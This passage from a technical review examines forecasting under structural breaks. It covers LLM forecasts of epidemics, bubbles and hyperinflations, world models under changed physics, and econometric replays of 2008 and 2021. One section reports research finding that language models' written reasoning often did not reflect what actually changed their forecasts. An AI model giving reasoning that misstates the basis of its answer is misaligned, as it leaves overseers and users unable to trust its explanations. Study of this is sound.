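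In a control series that grew in a straight line and then crashed in the same way, the correlation was +0.61 (+0.30 to +0.82), or +0.70 when the drop was permanent. A crash alone therefore does not put capable models at a disadvantage. A crash after exponential growth may do so because extrapolating such growth gives much larger numbers. A series that grows by 10 units a day gains 2,100 units in 210 days, but one that grows by 10% a day multiplies by about 490 million. A model that correctly identifies exponential growth and continues it will miss by far more after a reversal than one that does not identify it.

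Merrill and colleagues left out series in which explosive growth continues because they expected no effect there. Including them would be useful, since capable models might make up on these series for some of what they lose on series that reverse. The choice between models would then depend on how often growth reverses.

Not every reversal involves a structural break. The cut in β is one, but an epidemic also starts to shrink without any intervention once too few people remain to infect. The rules stay the same in that case, and a forecaster who knew them and the population would expect the reversal, but the models in this test had neither piece of information.

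### Size and post-training

Models of different capability also differ in their makers, training data and age. To hold these constant, Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's family of open models. They used the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each version continued 100 artificial epidemics and 100 linear series with no crash. The table shows CRPS at 210 steps, where lower is better. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series at both ends.

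| Version | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Linear series, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

Larger model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. Post-training raised the error at least tenfold on 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger, but it did so on no epidemics when forecasting 16 steps ahead.

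The prompts contained only raw numbers, without the chat format that post-trained models normally receive. The missing format might have handicapped these models, but there was little sign of this on the linear series. The comparison covers a single family of older models, and it cannot isolate which part of post-training is responsible, because that stage combines instruction tuning, human feedback and safety training.

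### Real epidemics, prices and bubbles

The same pattern appeared in real data, again given to the models as unlabelled numbers.

| Series | Horizon | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices from the end of 2005, 19 US metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
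| US measles, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 16 weeks | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the first three datasets because a reversal had occurred, so these results cannot show how often capable models would do worse in ordinary use. The measles data are better evidence of this because they include all 1,339 seasons in individual states that met basic requirements for data and size. Influenza, whose outbreaks grow less explosively, showed no reversal of the ranking (+0.14, p = 0.50).

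Even the measles sample involves some hindsight. In a second paper, *ForecastBench-Sim*, published in November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) note that the sample includes only sufficiently large outbreaks and that the researchers used the complete season to place each forecast origin before the peak. A forecaster in 1950 would not have known that a peak was still to come. Measles also rose and fell every year, so these seasons test how well models extrapolate a recurring pattern, not how well they handle a structural break. The result is also somewhat fragile, since the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks to about −0.20 without the three Mistral models.

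### How a threshold hides the error

Two forecasts tied on the Brier score in the first section's epidemic example, but the Brier score and CRPS can also rank forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose weekly cases are growing fast, and two forecasters predict the weekly number two months ahead. The cautious forecaster gives 50% to 400 cases and 50% to 2,000. The bold one gives 60% to 400 and 40% to 100,000. Growth then reverses, and the outcome is 400.

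On a yes-or-no question about whether cases would exceed 1,000, the cautious forecaster gave a probability of 50% and the bold one gave 40%. Cases did not exceed 1,000, so their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.16, and the bold forecaster has the lower, better score.

For the CRPS, the cautious forecaster scores 0.25 at each threshold between 400 and 2,000 and zero elsewhere:

0.25 × (2,000 − 400) = 400.

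The bold forecaster scores 0.16 at each threshold between 400 and 100,000:

0.16 × (100,000 − 400) = 15,936.

The bold forecaster is now about 40 times worse. Almost all of its loss comes from thresholds above 2,000, where the cautious forecaster has no loss. A question about 1,000 cases does not test those thresholds.

The measles forecasts show the same pattern. Merrill and colleagues converted the forecast percentiles into probabilities and computed Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes. At 16 weeks, more capable models did worse on CRPS but better at all nine thresholds, with correlations between capability and performance of +0.28 to +0.55. Their higher CRPS must therefore come mainly from thresholds that few real seasons reached.

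The appropriate score depends on the decision. A hospital that opens a ward when cases pass 1,000 needs a good estimate of the probability that they will. A health agency that orders vaccine in proportion to the forecast's 90th percentile spends more the further that percentile overshoots. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting either a score for the whole distribution or Brier scores at several high thresholds.

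### The 90th percentile

The pinball loss also scores each percentile separately. For a 90th percentile forecast, the loss is 0.9 for each unit the outcome falls above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit it falls below. In the simulated worlds, the correlation between capability and accuracy on this score fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210. For the 10th percentile, the correlation hardly changed. More capable models raised their upper percentiles to follow the growth but left the lower ones where they were.

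Most of the models' 90th percentiles were too low. A 90th percentile should lie above 90% of outcomes, but across all models it lay above 61% in the simulated worlds at 210 turns and only 21% for measles at 16 weeks. More capable models came closer to 90% in both cases. In the November paper, Lee and colleagues found the same bias in the measles forecasts at 20 weeks, where 82% of outcomes exceeded the stated 75th percentile, instead of the expected 25%. Treasury forecasts tended to be too high. Lee and colleagues reported in June that about half of the outcomes fell below the stated 10th percentile at the longest horizons.

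These findings are compatible if a few forecasts are far too high. Suppose 100 seasons all end at 1,000 cases. One forecaster always gives a 90th percentile of 500, for a loss of 450 each season. Another gives 1,200 in 99 seasons, for a loss of 20 each, and 10 million in the last. The second forecaster does better in 99 of the 100 seasons, but its average loss is about 10,000, over 20 times the first forecaster's.

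Something similar happened with measles, where the Mistral models averaged a CRPS of roughly 400 cases while several others exceeded 100,000. With about 1,250 seasons, a single forecast with a CRPS of 125 million is enough to raise a model's average to 100,000. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how often each model produces an absurd forecast.

Dividing errors by the typical size of each series does not solve this, because an overshoot by a factor of a million is just as large after scaling. The effect still appeared in the scaled scores for hyperinflation and for the declining quantities in the simulated worlds. Scoring the logarithm of cases would limit the influence of extreme forecasts. In the example with 400 cases, the two CRPS values become 0.40 and 0.88, so the bold forecaster is worse by a factor of about 2 instead of 40. This objection applies less to the Llama comparison,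 because its medians and paired rank tests do not depend on a few explosive series.

### More reasoning and more context

Nearly all the models in the epidemic and real-data tests used minimal reasoning, so more reasoning might fix the problem. In the simulated worlds, where models ran at their default settings, the correlation at 210 turns was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned and −0.42 for the full group. The −0.56 correlation is not statistically significant with so few models. Merrill and colleagues also reran three leading models on 300 measles series with extended reasoning. Average errors at 16 weeks had been between 520 and 628 cases, and they changed by at most 22 cases. None of these tests used a forecasting scaffold with search tools.

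Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed effects. For COVID-19, adding the country and start date raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Some of this gain may be leakage, since a model could reproduce the course of a well-documented epidemic from its training data. For measles, adding a sentence that said the numbers described a communicable disease raised the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08.

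Naming the series made no difference for hyperinflation, even though models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly about the episodes. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices but still followed the trend, giving a median about seven million times the actual outcome.

### Newer models and better information

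The November paper tested 24 models, 15 of which were not in the May study. Lee and colleagues replayed each simulated world 1,000 times from the same starting point and used scaled errors to compare forecasts with the resulting distribution. In Freeciv the correlation was +0.59 (+0.22 to +0.82), and it was positive at every horizon up to 150 turns, where the May study had found −0.36.

The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the questions changed. The November set has no numerical questions about treasuries, which had driven much of the earlier effect. Only 45 of its 300 numerical questions concern population, territory or the number of cities. Most of the others count things that accumulate, such as technologies and conquests. Lee and colleagues also did not test the newer models on the original artificial epidemics, so it is still unknown whether those models overshoot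 when explosive growth reverses.

Another test used new simulated epidemics and included a report that gave the population of 5,000 and the disease's parameters. More capable models forecast these epidemics better (+0.75, with an interval from +0.49 to +0.88). They also did better when the prompt announced a vaccination campaign starting the next day (+0.67, from +0.34 to +0.85). Capable models can evidently use information about an epidemic's limits, and about a coming change in its rules, when given that information.

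Models that outperformed weaker ones did not necessarily forecast well. Only 7 of the 24 models beat a simple calculation that applied the standard epidemic equations to the information in the report. In Freeciv, no model beat a baseline that assumed the same changes as in other games. The best model had an excess error of 0.40, compared with 0.07 for the baseline, though the baseline drew on games the models had not seen.

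### Reacting to news of a break

Replays also let researchers test how forecasters respond once a break has begun. In 400 cases, Lee and colleagues asked forecasters for a probability, revealed one fact about the next 30 turns, such as the start of a war or the loss of three cities, and asked again. They calculated the correct new probability from the replays in which that fact was true.

In the 185 cases where the news changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. They were much worse at judging how far to move. Averaged over the models, forecasts moved by 17 points, while the true probabilities moved by 7. Part of the difference may come from models correcting a poor first forecast. Across all cases, updating barely changed accuracy, and only 7 of the 24 models became more accurate.

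Updating did the most harm when the news was about the quantity being forecast, for example when a model learned that a civilization had lost three cities and then forecast how many cities it would have later. Robust forecasting devices have a similar weakness.

### Probabilities inside the model

The Brazilian forecast suggests that a model may hold information about its own reliability that its stated numbers leave out. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for such information with probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model, the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing the model. The simplest version averages the activations over the whole text into one vector x and computes

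w · x + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the result indicates how likely the model's answer is to be correct.

The main test used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to answer questions about world events. Sarfati and colleagues compared the probes' confidence with the model's stated confidence, using expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If answers given with 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, that group's gap is 20 points. The probes had a much lower error than the stated confidence, both for this model and for two general-purpose GLM models.

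The written reasoning was a poor guide to what drove a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed influential news articles from prompts, and in 23% of the cases with a large effect, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. Changes in the forecasts correlated more strongly with changes in the probes' readings (0.57) than with changes in the reasoning text (0.22). Forecasts were also largely fixed before the reasoning began, since a single pass without reasoning recovered most of the final answers and confidence levels. This may help explain why extra reasoning helped the measles forecasts so little, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

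These probes estimate whether a short answer about an event is correct. They do not supply a better 90th percentile for a growing series, and Sarfati and colleagues did not test them across a structural break. A break can also make a probe unreliable, because the probe is fitted to the relation between activations and past success. A probe is most likely to help when the model already represents the possibility of a reversal, as in the Brazilian case, because it can only detect information present in the model.

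## World models when the rules of the environment change

Many AI systems use world models to forecast what will happen around them when they act. A world model can predict its environment almost perfectly without having learned the rules behind it. Tests under the same rules may never reveal this, but it can matter a great deal once the rules change.

### How a world model learns and plans

A typical world model has two parts, as Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) explain in *stable-worldmodel*. An encoder compresses an observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers called the latent state. A predictor uses the latent state and an action to predict the next latent state. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between these predictions and what happened next in recorded episodes.

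A program plans by searching for actions that the model predicts will reach a goal. In Maes and colleagues' tests, it samples 300 action sequences, predicts where each would lead, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results and samples new sequences around them. After 30 rounds, the agent carries out the resulting sequence. This search can favour sequences that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

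Accurate predictions do not show which rules a model has learned. Suppose gravity is 10 metres per second squared in every training video, so that a dropped object falls 5t² metres in t seconds. One model learns this formula, and another learns ½gt², with gravity g as an input. They make identical predictions on every video. If gravity drops to 4, an object falls 2 metres in the first second. The second model predicts this correctly once someone supplies the new value, but the first still predicts 5 metres.

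### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a gap of this kind in a model of planetary orbits. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals.
2. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.
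3. They fine-tuned the model, which means that they continued its training on a new task. The task was to predict the gravitational force on each planet.
4. They used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the predicted forces.

Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Four other samples gave four other nonsensical formulas. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

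The general method, called an inductive bias probe, fine-tunes a model on many small artificial datasets and checks how it extrapolates from each one. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should treat two orbits alike when their masses, positions and velocities are alike. Across 100 such datasets, the orbit model often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for very similar ones.

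Results from the board game Othello suggest that a model needs only part of the board to predict the next move. Models trained on game records chose a legal move at least about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions were often wrong but still implied the correct set of legal moves.

### Does fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning can destroy the structure it is meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but froze the trained model and fitted only a linear probe to read the force from its activations. They then tested each method on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

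| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen model | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The probe did much worse on the raw positions, so most of its success came from what the model had computed. Symbolic regression on the frozen probe's output found a 1/r² term plus a remainder. The fine-tuning data may explain why the fully fine-tuned model failed. The star's mass was 1.0 in every example, and during fine-tuning the deeper layers lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass.

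Fine-tuning can also make a bad model look good. None of the world models predicted the explosion in a simulated supernova well. A frozen probe estimated the explosion's energy with an error of about 140%, which correctly indicated the failure. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, apparently because the network learned the new task from scratch.

The two studies measure different things. The frozen probe shows that the activations contain information about force, but not that the model uses it to predict orbits. The formula it recovered also only partly matches Newton's. Vafa and colleagues show what happens when someone adapts the model with limited data, as users often do after a structural break. If Internò and colleagues are right, fine-tuning on narrow data from the first weeks after a break could erase knowledge that still applies.

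Other models do reproduce physical laws. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six video generators on videos of simulated lamps hanging from a ceiling during earthquakes, training them only to match the videos. All six reproduced the lamp's resonance. Five also kept the lamp on the arc that a rigid rod allows and made wide swings slower, as in a real pendulum, although this slowing contributed only 0.74% of the squared motion in training.

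Five models produced the slowing when given two seconds of earlier motion, but only one, Wan, did so from a single frame. A model may therefore reproduce a law but fail to infer the state it applies to. Li and colleagues used new earthquakes, buildings and objects in their tests but kept gravity the same.

### New conditions under the old rules

World models can fail even when only the appearance of a scene changes. Maes and colleagues tested three world models on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The table shows the percentage of plans that succeeded. Starts and goals came from recordings of an expert in the first row and from recordings of random actions in the others.

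| Condition | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings | 94 | 78 | 92 |
| Random recordings, no other change | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| New starting velocity for the agent | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| New block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| New background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Changing the background colour reduced the success of LeWM and PLDM from about 51% to 6%, even though the colour has no effect on how the block moves. When a model fails after a real break, a change in appearance might therefore be the cause, rather than the new rules. The software can also vary mass, friction and gravity, but the published success rates do not cover those changes.

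Prediction error rose as conditions became less familiar, but within each condition, successful and failed plans had largely overlapping errors. An alarm based on prediction error might therefore detect that conditions have changed without identifying which plans will fail.

*ACWM-Phys* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests physical changes more directly. The researchers trained a video world model separately in each of eight simulated environments, then changed quantities such as the length of a rope or the size of a cloth. The table gives the squared error in the moving parts of the image.

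| Environment | Familiar conditions | New conditions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a rope | 2.61 | 12.86 | 4.9 |
| Move a robot arm | 13.45 | 53.80 | 4.0 |
| Push sand | 6.22 | 15.54 | 2.5 |
| Reach with a two-link arm | 5.63 | 8.89 | 1.6 |
| Move a cloth | 63.68 | 93.67 | 1.5 |
| Stack cubes | 10.93 | 13.40 | 1.2 |
| Pour water | 11.81 | 14.21 | 1.2 |
| Push cubes | 11.43 | 7.47 | 0.7 |

Xue and colleagues emphasize the robot arm and the cloth, which had the largest absolute increases in error, but the rope had the largest proportional increase. The rope was 2.0 to 2.8 metres long in training and 3.1 metres in the test, and length affects how a rope bends. Larger models helped somewhat. With four times as many parameters, error over the whole image fell by 32% for the robot arm's new positions and by 19% for familiar ones, but it was still almost four times as large in new positions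 as in familiar ones.

Most of these changes affect the inputs while the underlying laws stay the same, as with the record heat wave in the electricity example. A model that had fully learned the mechanics of ropes could have handled the longer rope.

### A common rule and a rare one

*World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduced TailWorld, a benchmark in which the rule itself varies. In its two-dimensional scenes, a disc collides with a movable pillar. The rule is how bouncy the collision is and the ratio of the two masses, neither of which is visible in a still image.

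The model receives a demonstration of up to six seconds that includes a collision. It then receives half a second of collision-free motion from a different starting state and predicts the next five seconds. For each starting state, the researchers compute one future under the demonstrated rule and a second under a rule that was common in training. A prediction closer to the second future suggests that the model did not use the demonstration.

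Rare rules always make up 5% of the training examples. Common rules appear as often as rare ones, four times as often or 16 times as often, so their share is 5%, 20% or 80%. Keeping the rare rules' share fixed separates the effect of seeing one rule rarely from the effect of seeing another rule often.

The table shows the average distance between predicted and true positions, in metres. RIFT is Xiao and colleagues' own method.

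| Model | Two-dimensional scenes | Three-dimensional scenes |
|---|---|---|
| RIFT | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| MaNGO | 0.177 | 0.208 |
| CoPhyNet | 0.190 | 0.202 |
| GEPS | 0.220 | 0.192 |
| CoDA | 0.261 | 0.193 |
| NCF | 0.299 | 0.177 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.438 | 0.587 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.469 | 0.686 |

Cosmos and Wan are general video generators that weren't trained on these scenes, so their large errors are unsurprising. The averages don't show how much of each model's error comes from following the common rule. Direct evidence of that bias is more limited. In a plotted example, MaNGO's predicted path after the collision is closer to the path expected under the common rule than to the true one.

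RIFT describes each rule by a list of numbers z and predicts the next position as

2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ + b(s) + A(s)z,

where p is position and s is the current state. The first two terms continue the present motion at constant speed, while b and A are learned corrections. Because z enters linearly, RIFT can estimate it from the demonstration by a form of least squares. It starts from rules seen in training and gives each a cost, which is higher if the rule fits the demonstration badly or needs a large adjustment to fit. It chooses a rare rule over a common one if

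cost of common − cost of rare > τ log(n_common/n_rare),

where n counts training examples and τ sets how much frequency matters. With τ = 1 and a ratio of 16 to 1, the rare rule needs an advantage of 2.77. If the cost is a negative log-likelihood, this means that the rare rule must make the demonstration 16 times as probable. With τ = 0, frequency has no influence.

If new scenes come from the same mix as the training data, a forecaster should favor the common rule, starting with odds of 16 to 1. After a structural break those odds are out of date, and the model needs more evidence than it should to abandon them. A break may also bring a rule that no model has seen. TailWorld's collision tests don't cover that case, because every rule in them had appeared in training, so they measure only how well a model recognizes a rare regime.

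### Learning the physics from a short trial

In *PhysiCalWorld*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested world models in scenes whose hidden physical properties had values that were not in the training data. They gave the models a short clip of an agent handling objects in the new scene. A separate network compressed the clip into one vector, which the world model then used in all its predictions for that scene. The table shows the percentage of 75 planning tasks in which the world model DINO-WM succeeded.

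| Task | Hidden property | Without clip | With clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Centre of mass | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| Move a two-link arm | Joint damping | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| Bounce a ball into a cup | Energy lost in the bounce | 44.0 | 80.0 |
| Slide a puck | Mass, friction and air drag | 26.7 | 56.0 |

Luo and colleagues write that without the clip, predictions "tend to regress toward an empirical prior". The clip must include contact or motion, because the model can't infer an object's friction while the object is at rest. After a break, someone therefore has to act under the new rules before the model can predict their effects.

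### How much physics to build in

A model can answer a question about a new law without a trial if its designers build in how the law can vary. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, tested how much they must supply. They used simulations of charged particles in a ring-shaped cavity, particles on a grid, and shallow water. In their structured models, a physical parameter θ, such as gravity or charge, enters as

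θ × g(z) + h(z),

where z is the state and the model learns the functions g and h. If both functions are right, changing θ gives the right dynamics for the new value.

Data from a single value of θ cannot separate the two functions, g and h. Suppose θ is 1 in training and the total, θg + h, is 5. Raising θ to 1.5 gives 7.5 if g is 5 and h is 0, but 6 if g is 2 and h is 3. Other built-in structure therefore has to keep the two parts separate. The structured models also include a learned energy function and a channel that can remove energy but never add it.

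| Model | Error in water after gravity rises from 1.0 to 1.5 | Correct runs after charge flips, cavity | Correct runs after charge flips, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full structure | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| No formula for the parameter | 1.06 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| No built-in structure | 2,500 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

In training, all the charged particles rotated in one direction. The unstructured model learned this direction as part of the dynamics and kept it after the charge changed sign. Unstructured models with 10,000 to 100 million parameters did not reliably solve the problem either, though Wang and colleagues call their results on model size inconclusive.

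The structured models also failed when they lacked the formula for a parameter. Changing an exponent in the water's pressure law raised the error about a billionfold, while a model given the missing formula succeeded. Luo and colleagues found a similar weakness in a network that received the true damping of a robot's joints as an input. It predicted well within the training range but much worse outside it. Their model that inferred the damping from a clip did better there, so extrapolation without a formula can succeed but is not guaranteed.

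Built-in structure can also prevent a model from representing a change. When the simulated system gained energy through a channel that the structured model allowed only to remove energy, the model set the rate to zero, while a version without the restriction followed the change. Designers therefore have to know which laws a break will leave intact. That is easier in physics than in economics, though climate emulators face a version of the problem as the atmosphere warms. The structured model also does not detect that gravity has changed, and can predict what happens under gravity of 1.5 only after someone supplies that number.

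### Returning to the old rule

A world model biased toward common rules resembles an econometric model that keeps forecasting a return to its old mean. Both base their predictions on a summary of the past that no longer applies.

Intercept correction worked in the savings example because the error was the same each period, but a world model's error after a rule change can vary with the situation. Suppose a ball used to keep 90% of its speed when it bounced and now keeps 50%. A model with the old rule makes no error until the ball hits something. It then overestimates the ball's speed after the bounce by 0.8 metres per second if the ball arrived at 2 metres per second, and by 4 if it arrived at 10. Adding the last error to the next forecast would not fix this. The model has to re-estimate the rule, and one clear collision may be enough to do so.

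The econometric model has an explicit mean, so an economist can calculate its bias after a shift of known size. A world model's tendency to follow common rules is spread across its weights, and no similar formula gives the size or direction of the resulting error.

### What the simulations leave out

The physical rules in these tests stay fixed within each episode. Luo and colleagues explicitly assume this and name fluctuating wind as a case their method does not cover. A model that has just inferred a table's friction might keep using that value after someone spills water on the table. Without breaks during an episode, the tests cannot measure how long a model takes to recover from one.

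Almost none of the evaluations use real environments, either. Xiao and colleagues tested RIFT on real videos of pendulums, and it had the lowest error of the methods compared, but a pendulum is one of the simplest systems in physics. Simulations leave out the sensor faults and gradual wear that can hide a change in the rules or imitate one.

These studies mainly measure distances, image errors and success rates, which don't show whether a model reports its own uncertainty. The closest exception is a conformal method that Wang and colleagues use to choose among candidate laws. The method should keep the true law among the candidates at least 90% of the time. It did so 73% to 90% of the time across four families of simulators, and fell below 90% in two families that differed from the calibration data.

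Researchers could use TailWorld to test directly whether a model's uncertainty is calibrated. Suppose only two rules exist, with training odds of 16 to 1. Before the demonstration, a calibrated model should give the common future a probability of 94% and the rare one 6%. After a clear demonstration of the rare rule, it should give almost all the probability to the rare future. A single predicted path cannot represent these probabilities, but a model that generates many possible videos could, and researchers could score those videos with the CRPS.

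## Replaying past economic breaks

Economists test forecasting models on past crises by replaying them. They fit a model to data up to a chosen date, compare its next forecast with the outcome, then move the date forward and repeat. This imitates real forecasting fairly well for a model that learns only from that data. It works much less well for language models, because one released in 2026 has been trained on text that describes how earlier crises ended.

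### British output and unemployment after 2008

Castle and colleagues replayed the Great Recession by estimating models on British data from 1958 to 2007, then forecasting annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) one quarter ahead, from early 2008 to early 2011. Their vector autoregression contained growth, inflation and the Bank of England's interest rate. The differenced version applied the same estimated coefficients to changes in these variables. The other methods in the table used past growth alone.

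Errors are in percentage points, and a negative average error means forecasts were too high on average. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error.

| Method | Average error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | −1.214 | 2.035 |
| Differenced vector autoregression | −0.024 | 1.144 |
| Autoregression | −1.128 | 1.646 |
| Autoregression with intercept correction | −0.103 | 0.980 |
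| Repeat the last value | −0.114 | 1.614 |

The vector autoregression forecast too much growth, as the theory of location shifts predicts, and differencing removed almost all of the bias. Differencing also reduced the standard deviation of the errors from about 1.6 to 1.1, although the theory suggests it should have increased. It probably fell because growth collapsed and then recovered instead of moving once to a new level, so the original model's error kept changing size.

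Annual growth is a favorable case for robust forecasting devices because each annual figure shares three of its four quarters with the one before, so the latest value is a good guide to the next. For growth over a single quarter, differencing cut the RMSE by 34%, compared with 44% for annual growth, and half of the bias remained. Castle and colleagues also used GDP figures as published in July 2011, which were better than the early estimates available to a forecaster in 2008. Errors in those early estimates would reduce the accuracy of robust devices most.

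For unemployment, by contrast, differencing raised the vector autoregression's RMSE for 2009 to 2014 from 0.901 to 1.101, with models estimated on data from 1865 to 2008. GDP had fallen by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. Castle and colleagues relate unemployment to the gap between the real interest rate and real growth, a relation that had held fairly steadily for 150 years. The Bank of England's interest rate cuts limited the rise in that gap. A model that used GDP growth instead of that gap forecast a large rise in unemployment that did not happen.

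The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only six annual forecasts. But Castle and colleagues also replayed 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift, and robust devices did better in both periods. A forecaster in 2008 would have needed to know which series was about to shift to choose the right method for each.

### American inflation in 2021

US consumer prices rose at an average annualized rate of 6.93% in 2021. The Survey of Professional Forecasters had forecast 3.89%, according to Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*. That figure makes the forecasters look better than they were at the start of the year, because it averages four surveys taken during the year. The forecast was 2.48% in the February survey and still only 4.62% in the November survey, when most of the year's data was available.

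Stevanović asked what a forecaster could have done in December 2020 with no later data. The starting point is a simple model of monthly inflation, an ARMA(1,1), which uses the previous month's inflation and the previous month's error. Beyond the first month, its forecasts follow

ŷₕ = α + ρŷₕ₋₁,

where ŷₕ is the forecast h months ahead. They converge on a long-run mean of α/(1 − ρ). Estimated on data from 1960 to 2020, α is 0.49 and ρ is 0.86, which gives a mean of 3.5%. The model's average forecast for 2021 was 3.52%, so it missed the surge because it stayed near the old mean.

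Stevanović then applied three corrections that draw on the inflation of the 1970s:

- **Intercept correction.** Fit the same model to data up to January 1978 and record its errors over the next twelve months. Add each error to the 2021 forecast for the same number of months ahead. A more cautious version averages the errors from 96 starting dates between 1973 and 1980.
- **Re-estimation.** Fit the model only to data from 1973 to 1980. This raises its long-run mean to about 8.3%.
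- **Kernel weighting.** Use every year, but give more weight to months in which oil prices were growing about as fast as in December 2020. The result rests on the equivalent of about 33 months of data, and the long-run mean rises to about 14%.

These corrections use an old break to adjust forecasts before the new one has appeared in the data, so they attempt to forecast a break by analogy. The intercept correction described earlier is instead made after a break and carries the latest error forward.

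The table gives each method's average forecast for 2021 and its average absolute error over the twelve individual months, calculated from Stevanović's monthly results.

| Method | Average forecast | Average monthly error |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept correction | 6.83% | 2.8 points |
| Cautious intercept correction | 5.00% | 2.6 |
| Re-estimation on 1973–80 | 6.19% | 2.1 |
| Kernel weighting | 7.82% | 1.9 |
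| Uncorrected model | 3.52% | 3.5 |
| Model that switches between two regimes | 3.29% | 3.8 |
| Five machine-learning methods, averaged | 3.00% | 4.2 |
| Model with drifting coefficients | 1.73% | 5.3 |

The intercept correction came within 0.1 points of the year's average inflation, but largely because its monthly errors canceled out. It forecast 4.75% for June, when inflation was 10.11%, and 8.28% for August, when it was 3.41%. Month by month, it was the least accurate of the corrections and only modestly better than no correction.

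The machine-learning methods were three penalized regressions, a random forest and a neural network. They used about 128 economic series but still did worse than the uncorrected model, which used only inflation. Stevanović attributes the poor forecasts to the mix of years in the sample, where decades of low inflation outweighed the few years that resembled 2021. The re-estimation supports this because it changed the years but not the equation.

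Adaptive models did not solve the problem. In December 2020 the switching model gave a negligible probability to its high-inflation regime, because no recent data suggested high inflation. The model with drifting coefficients adapted to the falling prices of early 2020, which moved its forecasts in the wrong direction. Even when Stevanović refitted the simple model each month with new data up to September 2021, its forecasts never went much above 5%.

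### How much the 1970s analogy owes to hindsight

Stevanović argues that the analogy was available in December 2020 because supply chains were under strain, oil prices were recovering quickly and monetary policy was loose. But some of this evidence became available only later. The main measure of supply-chain strain is an index that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York first published in January 2022. Stevanović also justifies starting the intercept correction in 1978 by saying that inflation then moved in ways that "closely resemble the configuration observed in early 2021", which a forecaster in December 2020 could not have seen.

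The forecast depends heavily on the starting date of the replayed errors. Replaying errors from starting dates between September 1977 and April 1979 gives forecasts for 2021 of 6% to 8%. Errors from 1974 and 1975 give negative forecasts, because inflation fell after the first oil shock. "The 1970s" is therefore not specific enough to produce a forecast. Re-estimation is less sensitive to the choice of years, and 34 of 56 choices give an average between 5.5% and 8.5%.

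Stevanović also tested the method on 1979, using the 1973 oil shock as the analogy. The uncorrected forecast was 8.00%, the intercept correction raised it to 12.92%, and the outcome was 12.45%. Re-estimation reached only 9.08%. Kernel weighting gave 7.71%, worse than no correction, because oil prices were not yet rising fast at the end of 1978. In another test, one of the corrections came closest for each of eight other price indices, but all eight measure the same surge in 2021.

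The best evidence that the analogy wasn't chosen in hindsight is that Stevanović used it in May 2021 to produce inflation forecasts far above any others then available. Stevanović had lived through the Yugoslav hyperinflation and had used a similar method for the pandemic recession. This evidence is limited, because the data already showed several months of rising inflation and because people seldom write papers about analogies that failed.

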